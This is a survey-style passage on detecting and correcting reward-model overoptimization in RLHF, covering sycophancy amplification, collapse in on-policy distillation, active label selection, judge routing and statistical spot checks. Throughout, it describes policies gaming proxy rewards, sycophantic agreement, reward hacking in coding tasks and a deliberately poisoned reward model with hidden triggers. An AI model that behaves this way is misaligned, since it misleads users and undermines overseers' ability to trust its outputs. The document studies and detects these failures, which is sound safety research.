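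Fresh labels did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten runs by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy performed badly. This is worrying for the correction loop because the labels were correct by design. But Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and only 45 of the comparisons in each round were between two new runs.

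### Preferences that labelers really had

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The reward model scored sycophantic answers above plain truthful ones 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored them above more helpful truthful answers 45% of the time. Crowd-workers usually chose the helpful truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. More labels from the same workers would probably have corrected some of the reward model's errors and reinforced others.

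Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much optimization changes the frequency of any feature. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that have the feature, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs with and without it. Under the ideal penalised policy, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

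In the 5% example at $\beta = 0.05$, $m_1$ is 485 million times $m_0$, so the share rises from 5% to almost 100%. When optimization is weak, whether the share rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few very high-scoring outputs can reverse the direction.

The average reward can favour correcting the user even when labelers choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is terrible. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model are log-odds, which average $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so the average reward slightly favours correcting the user.

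To see whether real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers could therefore predict the direction of the drift before any optimization, using only reward scores and a way to tell agreement from correction.

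More recent evidence suggests the pressure towards agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This is consistent with the finding that reward models favour agreement on a third of misleading questions and not on the rest.

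A proxy that rewards flattery is correct by the standard of labelers who like flattery. Flattery shows up as an exploit only if the gold reward also depends on something else, such as whether the answer is true.

### Rare bad responses that a teacher favoured

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) provides a close real-world match to the 5% example. It examines a training method in which a student model writes responses and a fixed teacher model scores them. Each token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, and training favours tokens with high advantages. The teacher therefore acts as a reward model.

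With one teacher, the student's accuracy on competition maths rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. With another, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model teaching a 1.7-billion-parameter one, training collapsed:

| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive responses | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

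The problem was visible in the student's responses before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked these responses by average advantage, the top-ranked ones were much longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. The teacher rarely wrote such text itself, so a developer who judged the teacher by its own answers would not have expected it to score such text highly.

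If only the share of cut-off responses had changed, the student's KL divergence would have been 3.1 nats. The usual signs of trouble were absent. The training loss converged smoothly, and the final responses were still highly likely under the initial student. That high likelihood is weak evidence that the responses were familiar to the initial student, because repetitive text tends to have a high likelihood anyway.

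Cui and colleagues then ignored every response that reached the length limit during training. This left only about 10% of the sampled responses to train on, but the student recovered from the collapse, and its average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With two larger teachers, the same change added 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. When they instead started from a student that had already learned to write cleaner solutions through supervised training, the collapse did not occur and accuracy reached 16.4%, although that student was also stronger to begin with.

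Both remedies kept the teacher's flawed preferences and removed the responses that triggered them. Masking worked because the bad responses shared an easily measured property. The experiments cover only small models and maths, but they show that developers can sometimes find an exploit by ranking the initial model's outputs by reward and reading those at the top.

### When training amplifies an inherited error

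Some errors inherited from the initial model do not grow relative to correct answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) consider a checker that accepts some wrong answers as well as the right ones. The ideal penalised policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as in the initial model.

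Real training differs from this because one network answers every question. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Initially, wrong answers were about 13% of accepted answers. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because whenever the checker rejected an answer to one problem, training also lowered that answer's probability on the others.

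When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, with large differences between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same error.

Li, Pandey and Chen also compared two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to higher true accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 at the higher one. The checker's reward stayed above 97% with either repair, so neither the proxy reward nor a count of the checker's errors would have shown which repair was better.

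A strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the initial model, was not always safe either. When the errors were scattered, it kept the wrong answers at their original share and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The researchers planted these errors in a toy setting and have not tested the explanation on a large language model.

### Small edits that reverse a preference

An exploit can also be a slight rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs of answers that reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had ranked correctly. Keeping the meaning the same, GPT-4o reworded the tokens to which the scores were most sensitive until the ranking flipped. In another test, the researchers added "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. They also tested hidden trigger words in a deliberately poisoned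 reward model.

They then trained a small classifier to recognise pairs whose ranking an edit had flipped. Given the reward model's raw internal activity, the classifier was right about paraphrases only 51–56% of the time on a harmlessness dataset, where guessing gives 50%. They next passed the activity through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as many features, few of which are active at once. This raised accuracy to 92–95% on the harmlessness dataset, and from 68–82% to 79–96% on a truthfulness dataset.

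The results suggest that a reward model's internal activity can reveal an exploit that a simple detector misses. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same kind of edit, and a developer monitoring a policy would not have examples of its next exploit. The edits also came from a search using the reward model's gradients, and a policy in training may find different exploits.

Recognising the edits was easier than repairing the scores. On the harmlessness dataset, whichever of the two repairs worked better on added phrases restored the right ranking for 81–100% of them, but for only 21–65% of paraphrases. The paper leaves monitoring these features during RLHF to future work.

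### Counting features in batches

These exploits change how often features appear, so developers can look for them by comparing batches of outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by plotting list format, length and copying during training alongside the values in the labelled data. Length and repetition also distinguished the collapsed student from the healthy one.

A developer who knows what to count can detect the change early. If lists make up 8% of ordinary answers, a batch of 500 answers contains 40 lists on average, with a standard deviation of 6. An alarm set at 58 lists, three standard deviations above the average, would usually go off by the time lists reached 12% of answers, long before they reached 50%. A developer who tracks a thousand features needs a stricter threshold to avoid constant false alarms, but 67 lists, or about 13% of answers, would be enough.

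Rare features can be even easier to detect. If a phrase normally appears in one answer in 10,000, it would appear three times in a batch of 500 only about once in 50,000 batches. A general out-of-distribution score would miss a change this small.

To decide which features to count, developers can measure before training which ones the reward model favours, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement. They can also train a classifier to distinguish the current policy's outputs from the reference policy's, which doesn't require naming any feature. In the 5% example, an ideal classifier would recognise all of the current policy's outputs and wrongly attribute only 5% of the reference policy's outputs to it, even though no single output is unusual. Tien and colleagues' experience suggests retraining the classifier regularly and keeping it out of the reward.

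The choice of prompts in the batch matters as much as the choice of features to count. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false claim, and the policy's rate of agreeing with those claims rises from 20% to 60%. Overall agreement then rises by only two percentage points, which is within the normal variation of a batch of 500. If all 500 prompts contained false claims, the count would rise from about 100 to 300, which would be easy to detect.

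Like other batch tests, counting can also flag changes that people like, and the developer needs human judgements of outputs with and without the feature to tell those changes from exploits. Counting is least useful when the overrated outputs share only a flaw that is hard to measure. If the 5% are summaries containing a plausible false claim, their length, format and wording may stay the same, and the developer can count them only by checking summaries against the posts.

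## Asking for new human labels where the reward model is uncertain

Labelers can read only a tiny fraction of what a policy writes, so developers have to choose which outputs to send them. An obvious approach, known as active learning, is to choose the comparisons that the reward model is least certain about. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works better than choosing at random. Most of them also measure how fast a model learns from the labels, rather than whether the labels reveal that the proxy is failing.

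Online iterative RLHF collects new human labels in every round of training, with or without a warning signal. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a selection rule picks pairs of answers, labelers compare them, and the developer updates the reward model and then the policy. Uncertainty only affects which pairs the labelers compare. Many recent studies skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats $\beta$ times the log ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities of an answer as that answer's implicit reward.

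### Rules for choosing what to label

Many selection rules use two numbers for each candidate pair. One is the estimated lead $m$, the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The other is a width $w$, set so that the true lead probably lies between $m-w$ and $m+w$. An ensemble can provide both, as the mean and a multiple of the spread of its members' estimates. The common rules are:

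- Ensemble variance: pick the pair whose lead the reward models disagree about most.
- Thompson sampling: draw one reward model at random from those that fit the labels, and pick the answer it scores highest. This often picks answers that might be the best and hardly ever picks clearly poor ones.
- Information gain: pick the pair whose label should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters.
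- Optimal design: pick a batch of pairs that complement each other. D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region of plausible parameters, and G-optimal design shrinks the largest remaining width.
- Optimistic and pessimistic selection: rank candidates by the top of their plausible range, or by the bottom.

Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with the difference between the two answers' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. For the same difference in features, a comparison in which both answers are equally likely to win provides about 2.4 times as much information as one in which one answer has an 88% chance of winning.

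Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a wide range matters only if it leaves the order of the two answers in doubt. Their simpler rule picks the pair with the highest value of

$$a = w - |m|$$

which is how much the width would have to shrink before the range excluded a tie. Here is the calculation for three made-up pairs of summaries:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
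|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lead $m$ | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Width $w$ | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plausible range | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $w - \lvert m\rvert$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The rule picks pair B. Ensemble variance would pick pair A, although its order is hardly in doubt. A rule that picks the pair with the smallest lead would choose pair C, where the lead is already known to within 0.2 points.

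The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of comparison, 99 with a true lead of 1 and one with a true lead of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle the order of a pair is roughly proportional to $1/\text{lead}^2$, so if each of the 99 needs one unit of labels, the close kind needs about 100. A rule based on width alone spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about 10,000 units in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each kind once its order is clear, so it needs only about 200. The proof assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly.

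A policy can still go wrong when the reward model orders a pair correctly. In pair A, the reward model might overrate the first summary by 1.5 points, so that its true lead is 0.5 instead of 2. That summary could then outscore a better one outside the pair, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the ideal policy would give it $e^{30}$ times its proper weight. Zhao and Jun's rule would request no labels for pair A while the order of any other pair remained in doubt.

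Comparisons also cancel any error that both answers share. If every summary the policy now writes ends with "What should I do?", the question raises both scores in a pair equally, and a labeler's choice between the two summaries doesn't show whether the question belongs there. To expose the error, a developer has to pair current summaries with ones from the reference policy or an earlier round.

### Early results

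Christiano, Leike and colleagues used ensemble variance to choose which comparisons to label in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early study of simulated robots and Atari games. This method improved label efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks, as Gleave and Irving (2022) recount in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. It worsened performance in some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

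Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label for language models. They trained 417-million-parameter reward models on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, a rule picked one of 16 randomly drawn comparisons, until it had used 4,096 labels. Ensemble variance, Thompson sampling and a rule that picks the comparison whose predicted preference is nearest to even all led to about the same test accuracy as random choice.

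To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. The variance among ensemble members had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's error, which is weak but not useless. If both quantities were normally distributed, the highest-variance comparison out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if the correlation were perfect.

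Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining disagree more, which is consistent with this explanation. The test may also have disadvantaged active selection, because the rules could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

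### Do the newer methods save labels?

Oh, Lee and colleagues reached a similar negative result with newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026). They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. The judges supplying the labels included three open reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork, and the safety-focused Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and with GPT-5 judges it did worse in all six comparisons. One cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

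The strongest evidence for active selection came from runs prone to collapse. Oh and colleagues detected collapse by testing the policies on seven standard benchmarks. The table lists every setting where average accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points under either method.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
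| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Instructions | Gemma 2B | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile, but the evidence is thin. Each figure averages three runs, and judging by the spreads, every large drop seems to come from one collapsed run. On that reading, about six of 81 runs collapsed under random selection and three of 81 under active selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

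The collapses also show that new labels may not help if their source is flawed. One Gemma policy received new labels throughout training from Beaver, the judge it was exploiting. By step 500, its answers had shrunk from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate had risen above 70%.

These results provide little evidence about ensemble disagreement, because Oh and colleagues selected pairs with a different rule. They kept the prompts on which the policy's answers had the highest entropy, then picked the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap usually means the order of the two answers is clear, so this rule would tend to pick pair A in the worked example.

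Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) report gains from active selection in *ActiveDPO*, but when they tested a rule of this kind, proposed by Muldrew and colleagues in 2024, it did worse than random choice with Llama 2. They suggest that labelling pairs with large gaps is useful early on, when the model ranks many of them wrongly, but later wastes labels on pairs it already ranks correctly.

Their own method measures uncertainty through gradients. For each pair of answers, they compute the direction in which the difference in implicit reward changes fastest as the policy's parameters change. They then pick pairs whose directions earlier labels have not covered. Longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so they rescale all gradients to the same length to avoid favouring short answers.

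In each round, Lin and colleagues chose 50 of 3,000 pairs that the current policy had written and used a reward model to label them. Across three models and two tasks, policies trained on the chosen pairs generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on random pairs, although in one case the two methods were about level by the last round. The same reward model also graded the policies, so a policy that learned the reward model's mistakes faster would also have scored better.

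Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty only in the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters. They approximate the layer's plausible parameter values with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. They sample from this distribution to choose a promising answer, then choose a second answer to compare with it. The second can be another strong answer, the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, or one that balances strength and uncertainty.

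With 1,400 labels, the best version of this method predicted a larger reward model's preferences 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% when the examples to label were chosen at random. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. All five settings tested beat random selection at both sizes. But the reward model had only 70 million parameters, the larger test was run only once, and random selection did worse with more labels than with fewer, which suggests the results are noisy.

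Zhao and Jun tested their rule on human labels from an existing dataset of helpful and harmless responses, training only a final layer on a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, it was more accurate on held-out pairs than random choice and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to even started slowly and caught up. Best-of-8 sampling with the reward models trained using their rule also produced better answers, according to two larger reward models, though some of the intervals included zero. Best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats from the original policy, so it puts little optimization pressure on the proxy.

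### Large gaps or close calls

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty. A rule then picked two answers for a language-model judge to compare, and the researchers retrained the ensemble after each batch. To test the resulting datasets, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and trained a separate reward model on each one. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

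| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely best answers (Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Pessimistic selection | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Likely best against likely worst (Thompson sampling) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest optimistic lead | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

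The two rules that select for a large difference in quality did well on both tests. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning. It was 1.9 points better for reward modelling, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful.

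Uncertainty probably explains little of this success. The best fine-tuning result came from always pairing a large model's answer with a small model's, which used no uncertainty estimates or labels. Melikidze and colleagues think that large differences in quality give a cleaner training signal than small differences between two good answers. Large differences are easy to find among 30 models of very different sizes, but they may be scarcer when a single policy writes both answers.

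This advice conflicts with Zhao and Jun's, since pair A has the largest optimistic lead in the worked example. The two studies differ partly because they have different goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so they request labels for pairs whose order is uncertain. DPO trains the policy to imitate the better answer and avoid the worse one, and a clear example of each can help even if the reward model could have predicted the label.

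### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can also send uncertain comparisons to a better judge during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that takes two answers together and outputs how much better one is than the other. This avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary reward scores. The model's last layer, an approximate Gaussian process, also produces an uncertainty score that rises as a pair's internal features get farther from those of the training pairs. When the score passes a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

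On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and R1 alone 92.3%. Sending R1 the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons gave 91.6% accuracy, while sending it the same number at random gave 89.1%. The uncertain comparisons took R1 longer, but uncertainty-based routing was still more accurate for the same computing time. With about 540 seconds of computing, it reached 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for random routing. Using R1 for every comparison took 1,113 seconds.

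A harder benchmark, RM-Bench, shows which errors this kind of uncertainty misses. Its easy comparisons give the better answer the more attractive style, its normal ones match the styles, and its hard ones give the more attractive style to the worse answer. Here are the accuracies when R1 judged 44% of all comparisons:

| Comparisons | Reward model alone | Most uncertain to R1 | Random ones to R1 | All to R1 |
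|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing on all three. It came within half a point of R1 on the easy comparisons but fell 13.6 points short on the hard ones, so many of the errors caused by style were among comparisons that the reward model was fairly confident about. A policy under optimization would tend to produce such errors.

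The effect on a trained policy was small. When R1 judged about 18% of the comparisons during reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about as many comparisons to R1 at random gave a win rate of 28.5%.

Routing corrects doubtful scores sooner, because R1's verdict replaces the reward model's estimate before the policy trains on it. However, Xu and colleagues did not retrain the reward model on those verdicts, so it keeps its errors, and the policy can still exploit them wherever the model's uncertainty is below the threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain comparisons to human labelers, which would add the policy's own outputs to the training data.

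### What further rounds add

None of these studies measured how much each round of retraining reduces overoptimization. The untested formula from Gao and colleagues includes a $\beta d\log k$ term for $k$ rounds. It predicts that at a fixed distance $d$ from the reference policy, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. If the policy instead moves to the new peak each time, the formula predicts that every round adds the same amount, because the gain at the peak is proportional to $k$.

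Existing measurements concern how much data is needed. In Melikidze and colleagues' study, policies trained on the best selections gained most of their benefit from the first 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 to match one trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection. Neither result shows how long a reward model would remain reliable against a policy trained to exploit it. Repeated retraining can fail, as it did in Tien and colleagues' study, where a robot performed badly after 50 rounds of correct labels.

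### Saving labels and catching a failing proxy

Nearly all the experiments in this dispute fix a labelling budget and compare the accuracy or quality of the resulting models, which tests whether a rule saves labels. To test whether a rule catches a failing proxy, researchers would need to train a policy hard against the proxy, track its gold reward, and count the labels needed to find and repair each exploit.

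The experiments provide only parts of such a test. Gleave and Irving's correlation and Xu and colleagues' routing results show that a reward model's uncertainty identifies some of its errors, but both used existing comparisons, not outputs from a policy that had exploited the model. Oh and colleagues recorded policies collapsing, but had no trusted labels to correct the judge with.

A selection rule that reduces the number of labels needed can be worse than random selection at finding an exploit. Suppose the current policy has written 3,000 pairs, 5% of them contain an exploit in one of the two answers, and the developer can label 50, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A random 50 would include at least one exploit 92% of the time. If all the reward models in an ensemble make the same error on the pairs with exploits, they may disagree unusually little on those pairs, and the 50 pairs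 with the highest variance might include none of them.

Rules that favour high scores are less affected by this problem. In the earlier example of padded summaries, all five reward models made nearly the same error. Selection by ensemble variance would probably miss such a summary, but both optimistic and pessimistic selection would rank it near the top, so a labeler would see it. The label would help if the other summary in the pair was not also padded.

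Developers can also split the budget of 50 labels, using 20 on random pairs and 30 on pairs where the ensemble is uncertain. The random pairs would have a 64% chance of including at least one exploit on which the ensemble members agree.

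## Sparse checks against trusted labels during training

Trusted labels on randomly chosen outputs can also measure directly how well the proxy is doing, which no warning signal can. In a spot check, a developer draws a small random sample of the policy's current outputs, gets gold judgements of them, and compares these with the proxy's scores. This can reveal an exploit even if it looks familiar and causes no disagreement between proxy models, provided that the sample contains it and the gold judgement is right about it. However, precise measurements take a lot of labels.

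### The gap between proxy and gold

The gap is the average proxy reward minus the average gold reward on the same outputs, once both are on a common scale. For the summarizer, the win rate against reference summaries works well as that scale. The Bradley-Terry formula converts proxy rewards into a predicted win rate, and labelers' choices give the actual one. If the predicted win rate is 75% and labelers choose the policy's summaries 55% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points.

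The gap often widens before the gold reward falls. A widening gap is therefore a reason to retrain the reward model, but the policy may still be improving. A fall in the gold reward is a better reason to stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint.

One version of this check needs no new labels. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the models while scoring it with both. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but not mistakes that the labelers made in both halves.

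### How many labels a spot check needs

Suppose labelers preferred the policy's summaries 60% of the time at one checkpoint, and the true rate has since fallen to 55%. The developer wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of labels needed at each of the two checkpoints is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

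where $p_1 = 0.60$, $p_2 = 0.55$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Twenty checkpoints would take about 30,600 comparisons, nearly half as many as in the whole Reddit dataset.

Larger changes take far fewer labels to detect. A fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390 labels per checkpoint, and the 20-point gap between predicted and actual win rates takes only about 40. Small spot checks can therefore catch a proxy that is badly wrong, but they will miss the early part of a slow decline.

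If a rare exploit appears in 0.1% of outputs, a random sample of $n$ outputs misses it with probability $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 labels. A sample of that size contains three cases on average, and the labelers have to recognise them. For an exploit in 1% of outputs, the chance of missing it falls to 5% at about 300 labels.

### Labelling the highest-scoring outputs

Reward exploits have inflated proxy scores, so developers can find them faster by labelling more of the high-scoring outputs. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of outputs, and 80% of these cases are among the 5% of outputs with the highest proxy scores. The exploit then makes up 1.6% of that group, and labelling about 190 of its outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. This doesn't help find the other 20% of cases, so some labels should still go to random outputs.

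Oversampling biases the averages unless the developer corrects for it. If half the labels go to the top 5%, weighting each of those labels by 0.1 and each of the others by 1.9 restores the original proportions.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted audits in two coding environments. A weak checker scored every program, and a strong checker could audit only some of those that passed. Targeted audits reduced reward hacking to near zero, but random audits with the same budget and the same penalty for a caught hack did not. The targeted audits used 28% of the labels a full audit would have needed, and held-out accuracy was within about two points of the full audit's.

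They also tried corrections that, like the weights above, are right on average. The corrections also reduced hacking in one environment, but the policies ended up 6 to 12 points less accurate. The corrected rewards were noisier, and that noise went into every training update. Such weights are therefore safer for measuring the gap than for computing the reward.

Labeling the highest-scoring outputs doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) trained small models to predict whether short synthetic programs were correct. Retraining on the 300 programs the predictor had ranked highest worked better than retraining on 3,000 random ones, while choosing programs by the predictor's uncertainty barely beat random choice. But with real Python code, 720 random labels did somewhat better than 720 labels on top-ranked programs. They tested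 two explanations for this and ruled out both.

They also found that the average gap can look safe while the top-scoring outputs are badly overrated. A language-model judge of real code generally scored programs too low, but the most overrated of 32 ordinary samples for each problem had an average gap of +0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting the judge's average bias raised its scores and widened that gap from 0.52 to 0.76 on the programs they tested. Developers should therefore measure the gap separately among high-scoring outputs.

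### Using the proxy to save labels

The proxy can also make the gold estimate more precise. If the labelled summaries happen to have higher proxy scores than the policy's summaries in general, their gold ratings are probably a little high too, and the developer can adjust for that. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies this technique, known as a control variate, to win rates:

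$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} - \alpha\,\big(\bar Z_{\text{labelled}} - \bar Z_{\text{all}}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average gold judgement, $\bar Z$ is the average proxy judgement, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. When $\alpha$ is optimal and many more outputs have proxy scores than gold labels, the adjustment multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold.

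The saving in labels shrinks as the proxy's correlation with human ratings falls. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports that a fixed GPT-4 judge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints as policies were trained against it. The 1,530 labels per checkpoint become 450 at a correlation of 0.84 and 960 at 0.61. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between GPT-5.2's preferences and people's, at which 1,480 labels would still be needed.

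A developer who keeps using the old $\alpha$ can get a less precise estimate than one who ignores the judge. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, as in the simplest version, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives about 0.32 per label for a judge that disagrees with people 32% of the time, unless the judge is heavily biased. Ignoring the judge gives at most 0.25. In simulations for *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a weight estimated from the labels approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one, so a falling weight is a sign that the proxy is failing.

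### Looking more than once

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. Over 20 independent checks of a healthy run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the checks, which raises the number of labels needed per checkpoint from 1,530 to about 2,900.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a more flexible tool called an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. If nothing is wrong, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer decides to stop, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks.

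For the summarizer, the developer could multiply the score by 0.55/0.60 each time the policy's summary wins and by 0.45/0.40 each time it loses. If the true win rate is 60%, the factor averages exactly 1. The score reaches 20 after about 580 labels on average if the rate is 55%, and after about 195 if it is 50%. An ordinary one-sided test for a drop from a known 60% to 55% needs about 600 labels, and the developer can check the result only once.

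The method detects proxy failure more slowly in long runs, because the score shrinks while the win rate is above 60% and then takes longer to rise once the proxy fails. Resetting the score to 1 solves this, but each reset adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

How often to check also depends on how quickly a run can go wrong. *EvalStop* (2026) simulated training jobs on a shared platform and settled on a check after every 15% of a job. Its detector had 98% precision, but the researchers chose the noise and the share of runs that hacked their reward in these simulations.

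### Checking one output in ten

Reddy and Karmakar provide the most direct test of sparse checks during reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 400 steps to write short Python programs. The gold reward came from running each program's tests. The proxy was a deliberately simple reward model that scored programs from features of their code, without running them. It was fitted to 1,600 programs written by the starting policy.

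One run kept this proxy frozen. A second, called "anchored", retrained it every 25 steps on test results for 10% of the policy's recent programs. A third retrained it on the same schedule but used labels from a language-model judge. A fourth used the test results themselves as the policy's reward.

| Reward | Final proxy reward | Final gold reward | Best gold reward during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
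| Frozen proxy | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

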